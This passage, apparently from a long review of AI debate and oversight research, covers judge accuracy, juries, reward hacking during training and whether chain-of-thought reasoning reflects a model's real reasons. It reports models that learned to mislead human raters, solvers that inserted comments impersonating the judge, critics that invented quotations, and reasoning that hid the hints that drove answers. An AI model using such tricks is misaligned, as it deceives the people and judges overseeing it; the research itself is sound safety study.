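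Part of the 16-point gain may also have come from the low starting point, since a group that begins below 50% will tend to improve if some of its members simply guess again. But the debates did correct people. Of the 23 who changed their answers, 19 moved from wrong to right, and guessing again would have sent only about 13 or 14 in that direction.

People who began with a false general belief gained most, going from 20% right to 44%, while the others went from 62% to 70%. Advocates of debate would hope for this pattern, but the first group was still wrong more often than right after the debate.

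The single adviser did more harm than the almost unchanged accuracy suggests. It corrected 16 people but misled 18, and average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. The debates also raised confidence, from 58 to 68, but accuracy rose too.

Judging may have been easier in the experiment than it would be in practice. A debater with a false statement had to defend a whole false picture, such as a world without reliable supersonic aircraft, which should be easier to refute than one subtle mistake. Judging was harder in other ways, because debaters had only 100 words per turn for three turns, and people reading a debate couldn't question the debaters or look anything up. Carro and colleagues also wrote the statements from sources such as NASA's without having specialists check them.

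### AI models in the judge's chair

Experiments and training runs often use a weaker AI model as the judge, because people are slow and expensive. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to several models and got much less consistent results.

| AI judge | Right before the debate | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
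| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a small model, were statistically significant. Most of these models already had the facts, so a debate could add little and could still lead them to abandon a right answer. Khan and colleagues' AI judges had no access to the stories, so the debaters could give them much more new information.

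Carro and colleagues also instructed some models to start from a false belief, to make them more like the human judges. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy then fell from 13% before the debate to 8% after it, whereas people with false beliefs had become much more accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20% under the same kind of instruction, so the effect depends on the model. It may also depend on the wording, since the instruction was to hold the belief sincerely but give it up if the debate provided strong enough reasons.

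Rahman and colleagues had reached a more optimistic conclusion about AI judges. They gave GPT-4o descriptions of their participants, including age, politics and views on COVID-19. These simulated judges were right after 78.5% of debates, compared with 70.1% for the participants, but they gave the same verdict as the person they were imitating only about 66% of the time. An AI judge may well be more accurate than a person on some questions, but it is a poor guide to what people will conclude, and a debate that suits one kind of judge may not suit the other.

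### Juries and the choice of judges

If individual judges are unreliable, several of them might do better. Carro and colleagues tested this with answers they had already collected, sorting 216 people into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. The groups' majority votes were correct 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. *Weighted voting* counts each vote in proportion to the judge's confidence, so one person who is 90% sure outvotes two who are 40% and 45% sure. With this method, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest figure for people in the study.

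Whether a majority vote helps depends on how accurate the individual judges are. The table gives the chance that the majority is right if everyone judges independently. The two rows use accuracy after the debate, first for all 92 judges and then for the 45 who started with a false belief.

| Chance that one judge is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 7 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57.6% | 61% | 66% | 94% |
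| 44.4% | 42% | 38% | 13% |

Majority voting in a large jury amplifies even a slight tendency among its members to be right or wrong. The real groups of three followed the same pattern. After the debate, the majority was right 83% of the time in groups where most members had begun with a true belief, and 42% of the time where most had begun with a false one. The overall figure of 62.5% is the average of these two results.

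That makes the choice of judges at least as important as their number. Whoever chooses them can test people on similar questions with known answers and keep those who do well. Selecting people for holding the right belief isn't an option, because that would require already knowing the answer. Michael and colleagues' two best judges were right in all 36 of the debates they judged between them, and the better half of the judges were each right at least 90% of the time. Luck probably inflates these figures, since Michael and colleagues ranked the judges by the same debates, but the differences between judges look large enough to be useful in choosing them.

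Readers' confidence can also help sort their verdicts. In Carro and colleagues' study, 61% of people who had read a debate were right, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more. An organisation could accept confident verdicts and send the rest for further review. At a threshold of 85, though, only about 28% of verdicts qualified, and a quarter of those were still wrong.

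In one experiment, discussing a debate did not make people judge it more accurately. After groups of two to four people read a debate and talked it over, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. Among AI judges, the accuracy of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 49% to 44% when they had to reach agreement. Panels of seven judges drawn at random from five different models improved from 58% to 64% by discussing, but those judges also had different made-up personalities, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped. On this evidence, people should vote separately before they hear what the others think.

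A jury's vote corrects mistakes that differ from one juror to the next, but not mistakes that most jurors share, which debaters could learn to cause. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 369 people in which style of argument alone moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using it, whether that side was right or wrong. Carro and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Voudouris, Witte and Akata that a varied jury may be harder to exploit because its members are less likely to share a weakness. Nobody has yet tested this with human jurors and debaters who are trying to exploit them. Carro and colleagues call their own jury results preliminary.

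### A right verdict from a misleading debate

So far the measure of success has been whether the judge reaches the right verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that this measure is too narrow. They distinguish a guarantee about the claim under debate from the safety of the whole interaction. A protocol might ensure that the verdict is correct and every statement is accurate, yet still leave a debater free to influence the judge's other beliefs.

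Suppose the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, and it is. A debater could prove this with photographs of rust, load measurements or a list of missed inspections. If it always chooses the evidence that hints at poor maintenance, the judge will correctly close the bridge but may also blame the maintenance company. The opponent had no reason to object to that suggestion, because the debate wasn't about who was to blame.

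Holland and colleagues describe the debater's aims with a simple formula:

*U = Φ + λΨ*

Here *Φ* is how well the debater does its official task, such as winning the debate, *Ψ* is how far it advances some other aim, and *λ* is the weight it gives to that aim. If one argument would win 90% of the time and another only 60%, a debater with a small *λ* picks the stronger one. But on most questions there are many ways to win, and if two arguments would each win 90% of the time, even a tiny *λ* leads the debater to pick the one that better advances its other aim.

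They then prove that this freedom exists in one of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' debate protocols, where Alice reports a long series of probabilities and Bob can challenge any that is clearly off. Alice can shift each report by too little for Bob to prove an error, in a direction that depends on a fact outside the debate. Each report reveals almost nothing about that fact, but over many rounds the transcript can reveal a great deal. Alice's chance of winning hardly changes.

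Their partial remedy lets Bob also challenge the average of her recent reports. Random errors tend to cancel in an average but a steady tilt doesn't, so checking 100 reports together exposes a tilt about a tenth as large as checking one would. This makes more work for the judge and blocks only this trick.

The argument is theoretical, with no human judges. It is convincing as a warning about what the experiments left out, since most of them scored little beyond the verdict. Carro and colleagues came closest to measuring the wider effect. In one condition, they asked about a different question after the debate to see whether true beliefs would spread to related questions. A misleading impression could spread in the same way, and a test limited to the question under debate would miss it.

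### The experiment that would settle it

Nobody has yet tested strong AI debaters on experts' real decisions with the whole file open to everyone, which is how institutions would use debate. The questions so far have been about stories, published facts and puzzles, and nearly all the judges have been students or online workers.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an experiment that could serve as a model, although it didn't involve debate. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who never answered a lawsuit, and the court still has to check that the claimant's paperwork meets certain requirements. Participants each reviewed 12 cases, with ten minutes per case and links to the case files. Only one of the two groups had an AI assistant, and the researchers compared both groups' decisions with reference answers.

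A version for debate would randomly assign people who make these decisions for a living to four groups. The first would work alone. The second would have an assistant that gives its best answer. The third would have a single adviser that argues for the wrong answer half the time, to allow comparison with the earlier studies. The fourth would read a debate between two copies of the strongest model available. A fifth group with dissenting explanations would also be useful. Everyone, including the AI systems, would see the same file and have the same amount of time. Senior lawyers with no time limit would settle the right answers beforehand, and the researchers would include plenty of cases that the assistant gets wrong.

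Detecting a rise from 80% to 85% would take about 900 decisions in each group. If each person judged 12 cases, that would mean at least 75 people per group, and rather more in practice, because one person's decisions tend to be similar. The study would be expensive, but much less so than introducing debate in courts or hospitals and later finding that it doesn't work.

The most important comparison is between the debate and the ordinary assistant. If experts who read the debate made fewer mistakes, and especially if they caught more of the assistant's errors without rejecting more of its right answers, that would be the strongest evidence for debate so far. If the debate beat only the adviser who was wrong half the time, it would be worth using mainly with systems that people have reason to distrust. If experts did no better with the debate than on their own, the hidden stories probably explain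 most of the earlier success. The researchers should also ask the experts afterwards what they believe about matters outside the verdict, such as whether the claimant's lawyers seem careless, and compare their answers with those of people who read only the file.

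## Does training reward the truer explanation or the more persuasive one?

The AI debaters in those experiments were instructed to argue but weren't trained on the judges' verdicts. But Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, and training makes a system better at whatever persuades the judge. Being right and looking right both help it win, and the judge's score doesn't distinguish between them.

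Suppose a system answers 60% of questions correctly, and its judge approves 95% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The table shows two ways the system could raise its approval rate.

| What changes | Answers the judge approves |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% |
| The system answers 65% of questions correctly | 76% |
| The judge approves 60% of wrong answers | 81% |

Here, a system gets more reward by making its wrong answers more convincing than by getting more answers right. Being convincing may also be easier to learn, because a confident tone can help with almost any problem, while a new mathematical skill helps with a few kinds. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system raises the score a judge gives it without doing the task better.

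### Training on human approval

The early evidence with human evaluators comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings.

One of their models answered questions about stories and argued for its answers. They trained it in two ways, using predictions based either on people's verdicts on similar arguments or on general preferences between chatbot answers. Another model wrote programs. They had too few human ratings of programs, so they rewarded any that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. In a pilot study, people had mostly checked programs with a couple of simple tests of their own.

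Afterwards, 35 people judged the story answers, with the story in front of them and three minutes for each answer. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each and the option to run it. None of them knew whether the work came from before or after training.

| What training rewarded | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
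| Story answers, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story answers, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct than before training. In the first row, people reached the wrong verdict 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and ran slightly more tests, so lack of effort doesn't explain the errors.

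Before training, the story model sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other. After training, its arguments were consistent and the evidence it invented was more believable. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests. One program written after training passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the program from before training passed 58.3%.

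When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem. Wen and colleagues also tested a detector based on a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified bad code from a model trained to sabotage programs, but it did little better than guessing on their own models.

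The models were small and have long been surpassed. The evaluators had too little time and no second system to point out problems. The reward for programs was designed to imitate a human weakness.

### Training on an AI judge's approval

Training needs far more verdicts than people can give, so developers often use an AI model as the judge. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school mathematics with judges that saw each problem and solution but not the correct answer. The table gives the smaller model's results on problems it hadn't trained on.

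| Judge | Correct answers, before → after | Answers the judge accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |

Even the largest of these judges accepted some obvious mistakes. In one problem, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The larger of the two trained models worked out all three numbers correctly but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and it still got a score of 0.82 out of 1.

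Wang also trained both models on the true answers. The larger one then improved by 5.4 percentage points, which it hadn't done with any judge. The smaller one didn't improve detectably, but it also didn't collapse as it had with the weak judges, so those judges probably caused the collapse.

In two comparisons that Wang planned in advance, the judge with the larger capability lead over the model it judged was easier to fool. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones limited the damage more. Nearly all the judges were at least as large as the model in training, so the experiment provides little evidence about a weak judge supervising a stronger system, which is the case debate is meant for.

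Reward hacking can affect explanations even when the answer stays the same. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that rewrote another AI system's instructions to improve that system's scores. The judge gave higher scores to explanations containing certain keywords, so the optimiser made every explanation begin with a standard passage full of them. The scores rose, although the passage added nothing to the explanations.

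In the prover-verifier game, researchers deal with such tricks by retraining the checker after each round. Debate usually keeps the judge fixed and relies on an opponent to expose the tricks.

### What a critic adds before any training

An easy first test is to have existing models debate and see whether a weaker judge gives better verdicts. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) did this on nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as debater and mostly weaker models as judges. Debate led to better verdicts than a single adviser assigned a side at random. It also beat the judge working alone when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, but otherwise it had little or no advantage over the judge alone.

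In another version, the adviser chooses which answer to defend, which is closer to what happens in training. The judges found the adviser equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong, so training it on their verdicts would reinforce its mistakes as readily as its correct answers. When the adviser faced an opponent, the judges rejected many more wrong answers, but also somewhat more right ones.

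Neither longer debates nor choosing the most persuasive of four drafts made the judges more accurate. Kenton and colleagues consider both results mildly negative signs for training, since choosing the most persuasive draft is a crude imitation of training.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) identified when a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger one's answers to programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One copy of the stronger model wrote an answer, and another copy said whether it agreed and why. Nothing was hidden from the judge. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings. In all three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. These judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers, without rejecting noticeably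 more right ones.

In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at classifying answers and seemed to make the judge less careful. When one of these judges worked without a critic, it checked the solution itself in 67 to 82% of the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues examined. With a critic, the share fell to between 16 and 31%. Further replies from either side made no measurable difference in any pairing.

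After adding mathematics problems, Elasky and colleagues found the critic helped in five of eight pairings, but they suspected the judges were mostly "rubber stamping" the critic's opinion. In one pairing, the judge's hit rate was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Such deference is close to the loophole Christiano found in advisor games.

A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that this was "a scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate, because the critic was free to agree. Elasky and colleagues accepted the description. Their results therefore don't show what happens when training rewards the critic for winning.

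### Training models to win debates

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small model by having it debate copies of itself about stories the judge couldn't read. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which they had adjusted to imitate human verdicts. As the debaters got better at winning, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. When they trained the same kind of model to persuade the judge without an opponent, it became more convincing, but the judge became no more accurate.

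By the end of training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start. The lone adviser quoted 70% fewer, though this figure varied a lot, and nearly all the quotations in its second speech repeated those in its first. The debaters that did well with the original judge also did well with a judge not used in training (correlation 0.98). For the lone advisers the correlation was only 0.51, so some of them had probably learned tricks specific to the original judge.

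Refuting the other side apparently helped little. The judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time after reading two speeches by advisers who hadn't seen each other's arguments. Most of the benefit came from seeing evidence for both answers, so Arnesen and colleagues' result is weak evidence about judges who have the whole file.

### Google DeepMind's training experiment

In August 2026, Google DeepMind reported a more demanding test in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026). RLAIF is RLHF with an AI judge in place of human raters. The test used hard competition mathematics and hid no information from the judge. The model in training was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged and could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly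 below that level and soon passed it.

Each round of the game worked like this:

1. The model, acting as *solver*, reasons privately and then writes a solution with a final answer.
2. The same model, acting as *critic*, reads the solution, reasons privately and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six of the eight votes favour the solver, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.
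5. Training adjusts the model in both roles.

The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress. For comparison, they trained a solver without a critic, and another that was rewarded for correct answers instead of for winning the judge's votes.

The lone solver's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to add comments to its solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such comments, and later nearly all did. It also invoked authority and declared problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

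With a critic, the impersonation disappeared, and the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy reached a slightly higher peak and stayed near it.

| How the solver was trained | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge's votes, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge's votes, with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Kenton and colleagues describe this as recovering 45% of the gap. The gap is the difference between training on the judge's votes alone and training on true answers, and the calculation is:

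*(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 ÷ 4.67 ≈ 0.45*

The 45% represents a gain of only about two percentage points. It is also imprecise, because the figure for true answers comes from a single training run. If that run had peaked one point higher or lower, the share would have been 37% or 57%.

More importantly, accuracy didn't fall after the peak. Developers with no answer key can't tell when a lone solver starts to get worse, because its reward is still going up, so a method whose accuracy holds steady is much safer to use. However, Kenton and colleagues trained the debating model at a quarter of the learning rate to keep the game stable, and only half of its practice was in the solver's role. This gentler training may have delayed some of the hacking. A lone solver trained at the same slow rate would be a useful comparison.

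The experiment also showed that instructions carry little weight against rewards. The researchers told some solvers to give wrong answers, and one revealed this by writing that it was supposed to get the answer wrong. Training stopped the solvers from following this instruction, with or without a critic, and accuracy peaked at a similar level to before. Training also weakened an instruction the researchers wanted to keep, which told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. The critic often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded anything.

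### The critic's advantage

The critic can also hack the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour whoever wrote more. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a shorter account, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. They think the critic has a built-in advantage because it can tailor its attack to a finished solution, while the solver must prepare for any attack.

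The successful runs limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. This kept the game balanced, but a short limit may leave too little room to explain a subtle error to a judge who didn't notice it, as in the iceberg debate. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and expect that training with debate would lead to judge hacking by default without such restrictions.

The limits didn't make the critic honest either. It pointed out steps the solver had skipped, but it also complained about harmless ambiguities and used bold type and capital letters. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and keeping its verdicts under fifty words. Against this judge, the critic routinely invented quotations. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable again, and the solver was nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge. However, the solver also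 started using capital letters and making accusations.

A separate test suggests that a critic can learn to identify correct solutions more easily than it can learn to convince a judge. Kenton and colleagues trained the critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do so reasonably well. It improved only slowly when they rewarded it for persuading the judge of the correct verdict.

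Brown-Cohen and Kenton aren't very worried if the critic lies, because they keep only the solver's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, whose job is to find any weakness in the case. Tolerating a critic that lies is reasonable if the aim is a better solver, but it doesn't help someone like the loan officer, who would have to decide which of the critic's objections to believe.

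The experiment also didn't measure whether the solver's explanations were true. The judge voted on the final answer, and a solver can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. The solver relied on shortcuts even with a critic. So training with a critic rewarded right answers more reliably, at least in mathematics, but the evidence that it rewarded truer explanations is much weaker.

### Why similar experiments disagree

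Kenton and colleagues compare their results with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained a solver and a critic on mathematics in much the same way. The critic learned to condemn solutions whether or not they were wrong, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones, even as the solver's accuracy kept rising. In one version, the critic first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

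A solver can learn to give right answers even if the judge rejects most of them, because its training depends on the difference between the judge's approval rates for right and wrong answers. If the judge approves 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, the solver still does better by being right. A lone solver whose judge approves 98% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones gains much less by being right, even though its judge approves far more answers.

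Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the difficulty of the task. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems and recognise most mistakes before training, so it had little left to learn. Kenton and colleagues suspect that this is why Wells and colleagues limited the length of its reasoning. Kenton and colleagues' own model was more capable, and its problems were harder. Their explanation is plausible, but the word limits probably matter too, since DeepMind's own critics also came to dominate the game without word limits.

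Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training at all. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by generating 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then selecting those that did best with a weak judge. On programming problems without a critic, more selection produced solutions that won the judge's approval more often but were correct less often. Adding a critic reversed this, but using the strongest critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no difference to accuracy.

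In DeepMind's preliminary runs, by contrast, a critic that stayed fixed while the solver trained did no better than having no critic, and sometimes did worse. The results may be compatible, because selection can only pick from solutions the model already produces, while training can discover a trick that works on every problem, such as impersonating the judge. A fixed critic may never learn to counter such a trick. Arcadia Alignment's main results also rest on only 28 questions, and the researchers say they can't rule out a small benefit from a better critic.

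### A test with human judges and no answer key

All the experiments that trained a system against an opponent used AI judges, on mathematics or reading questions with known answers. Wen and colleagues tested people, but without an opponent. Nobody has yet trained a system against a critic and then measured whether people approve more of its mistakes. People may respond to different tricks than AI judges do, and Liu and colleagues found that style of argument alone can sway people's verdicts.

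For tasks without known answers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful AI judge, kept out of training, as a substitute for the truth. This would be cheap and might reveal crude tricks. But the more powerful judge could share a weakness with the judge used in training, and would then approve the same persuasive mistakes.

Researchers could also create tasks whose correct answers they know but don't use in training. For example, they could decide whether a treatment works, then simulate the results of a medical trial with a misleading pattern built in, such as healthier patients being more likely to receive the treatment. The AI system would see only the data and write a report recommending for or against the treatment. Weighing the evidence would require judgment, as it does in a real trial, but the researchers would know which reports were wrong.

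The proposed experiment would train one system on an AI judge's approval alone, a second on the judge's approval with a critic also taking part, and a third on the truth. At several points during training, doctors would read reports from all three without knowing which system wrote each one. Some doctors would also see the critic's objections.

The most informative figure would be the share of wrong reports that doctors approve. In Wen and colleagues' first experiment, that share began at 41%. Detecting a rise from 41% to 51% would take about 390 judgments of wrong reports for each system at each stage, and somewhat more if each doctor judged several reports.

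If this share rose for the system trained on approval alone but stayed level for the one trained with a critic, and the second system's reports also became more accurate, that would be strong evidence that adding a critic makes training reward truer explanations. If it rose for both, the critic would have protected the AI judge but not the people relying on it. The doctors should also mark faulty reasoning in reports that reach the right conclusion, because a correct recommendation could still rest on a false explanation.

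The researchers would need to repeat the test with critiques of different lengths, perhaps 50, 150 and 500 words. Explaining why a treatment looks effective when healthier patients receive it can easily take more than 150 words. If debate worked only with shorter critiques, it would be hard to use for decisions where the important mistakes are complicated.

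## Is the explanation the real reason for the decision?

Suppose a man who earns €32,000 a year and owes €14,000 applies for a loan. The lender's AI model refuses him because of his postcode. A second system has to defend the refusal to a loan officer. It points out that his debts equal 44% of his income, and that people who owe that share of their income have defaulted twice as often as other borrowers. Both statements are true, and the officer upholds the refusal.

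She now knows that a lender could reasonably refuse this man, but she doesn't know why this lender did. If she assumes his debts were the real reason, she will misjudge how the model treats other applications.

| Application | What the officer would expect | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| His own | Refuse | Refuse |
| Same postcode, debts of €2,000 | Grant | Refuse |
| Different postcode, debts of €14,000 | Refuse | Grant |
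| Different postcode, debts of €2,000 | Grant | Grant |

If he asks how he could get a loan, she will tell him to pay off his debts. He may spend two years doing so, and the model will still reject his application. The argument about his debts was a sound justification for the refusal, but a faithful explanation would have mentioned his postcode.

### What the main proposals reward

The argument about debts would pass under most proposals for a second system, because they reward reaching the right verdict, not giving its true cause. In DeepMind's training experiment, the judge voted only on whether the final answer was correct. Kim and Lee's translator has to keep the solver's answer but not its reasons. Carro and colleagues told each debater to persuade the judge that an assigned statement was correct and forbade it to concede, so the real reason for a debater's position was always the assignment.

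Barnes and Christiano accept that even an honest debater may have to argue in a form unlike its own reasoning. In their version, the debaters argue about which of two answers is better. They wanted a model to reveal the consequences it expects from a plan it recommends. Someone who knew those consequences could reject a dangerous plan without knowing why the model had proposed it.

Debaters could also argue about the cause of the decision, for example whether the model refused the man a loan because of his postcode. The game would then reward the debater who named the true cause, but only if the judge had evidence about it, and the loan file contains none.

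### Whether the real cause matters

One view is that a sound justification is enough to approve a single decision, just as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is valid no matter how Claude came up with it.

The opposing view is that people usually rely on a system more than once, and they need to know the real cause of a decision to predict how the system will act in the next case. Many people would also object to refusing applicants because of where they live, however large their debts.

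Justifying decisions one at a time can also hide a pattern. Suppose a lender has 100 borderline applicants, any of whom it could reasonably accept or refuse, and its model refuses the 50 who live in one district. An officer who reviews each refusal separately will find a good argument for all 50. Borderline cases may be common. Zhou and Joachims searched for statements about defendants and found that 68% of the test cases had statements that could defend either verdict.

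The two views differ less if the lender fixes its standard in advance. If its written policy is to refuse anyone who owes more than 40% of their income, the man's refusal is right whatever produced it. But the lender must then also refuse people in other postcodes who owe as much. A justification is therefore enough if the lender set the standard first and applies it to everyone, but not if the second system can pick the standard after seeing the decision.

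### Does written reasoning show what drove the answer?

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a *chain of thought*. If this text reflected the model's real reasoning, the officer could look there for the postcode. Researchers often assume that it does. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to classify 1,000 papers involving chains of thought. They estimate that 21.7% depend on this assumption, including 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

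They also describe the best-known early evidence against this assumption, from a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues. The researchers reordered the options in a prompt's multiple-choice examples so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B on the next question, even when it was wrong, and wrote detailed reasons for it. The models' accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but their explanations never mentioned the pattern.

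In 2025 Anthropic tested models with much more training in step-by-step reasoning. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the model's answer. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The hints included a user's suggested answer, a visual pattern and information in the question's metadata. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did, so unfaithful reasoning doesn't seem inevitable.

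Young also counted keywords and found signs of acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. This matters because a loan officer or an applicant will usually see only the final answer. The exact rates are uncertain because Young's earlier work found that three ways of classifying the same responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Tests with planted hints have other weaknesses. Barez and colleagues cite a warning that these tests can make models look less faithful than they are. Newer models also follow such hints less often, which leaves researchers fewer cases to examine. And a hint such as "the answer is C" is easier to recognise and report than a slight preference learned from millions of examples.

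### Short, empty and unreadable reasoning

A chain of thought can also become less informative because the model writes less of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which another AI model read Astra's chain of thought and tried to work out what had influenced Astra's behaviour. The task was harder than with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought and more often left them empty or nearly empty. Most of the difference disappeared when Astra wrote more.

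In a set of health questions called "Patient opinion", a planted change still shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave "an independent-looking rationale". The loan officer received a similar rationale when she heard about the debts. However, Astra, the newer model, mentioned the planted change in its final answers to these questions more often than Sol did, so it was not less open in every respect.

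In another of OpenAI's tests, the user asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told Astra to think about anything except the question. Astra's chain of thought described sunlight crossing a wooden desk, and its answer was still correct. The model was following instructions, and the question needed little reasoning, but the example shows that a correct answer can follow a chain of thought that has nothing to do with it.

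Some chains of thought are hard for people to read. Davies and Bearman (2026) note in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that models sometimes use words in ways that are unnatural to human readers. When OpenAI published chains of thought from an incident involving its agents, it printed "plain-language interpretations" beside them. Google DeepMind, by contrast, describes the reasoning of its Gemini 4 Argon as legible, though harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

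Davies and Bearman distinguish three ways a readable text can be unfaithful, each of which needs its own test.

| What is wrong with the text | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The model settled on an answer and wrote the reasons afterwards | Plant a hint that changes the answer, and see whether the text mentions it |
| Writing helps the model calculate, but the words don't describe the calculation | Alter the text, and see whether the answers get worse |
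| The exact wording carries a hidden code | Reword the text without changing its meaning, and see whether the answers get worse |

They found that no leading developer reports results for all three. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company has seen no evidence of hidden codes in Astra's reasoning. The overview also concludes that researchers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought.

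### How well explanations predict the next case

If a faithful explanation tells people how a system will act next time, researchers can test an explanation by asking someone to predict the system's next decision. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases. In one task, a model decided whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. Five other AI models then predicted its answer for a real patient whose record differed from the first patient's in at most two details, once without the explanation and once with it.

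The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

*(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)*

If the predictors are right 75% of the time without the explanation and 82% with it, the score is 7 ÷ 25, or 28%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Their explanations therefore contained information about how the models decide, which counts against dismissing all such explanations as invented.

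But 5 to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and cited the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. Anyone relying on the stated principle would have predicted that it would go straight on again.

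Mayne and colleagues also replaced each model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations predicted their behaviour only slightly better. For the GPT-5 family, the score was 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with other models'. In all five families, other models' explanations gave roughly nine tenths of the benefit.

A second system's justification can be a good guide to the first system's next decision if both systems weigh the facts in similar ways, as capable models probably do when they assess a heart patient. It is likely to fail when the first system decides for an unusual reason, such as the patient's postcode, which is when people most need to know the real reason.

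### Changing the file to contest a reason

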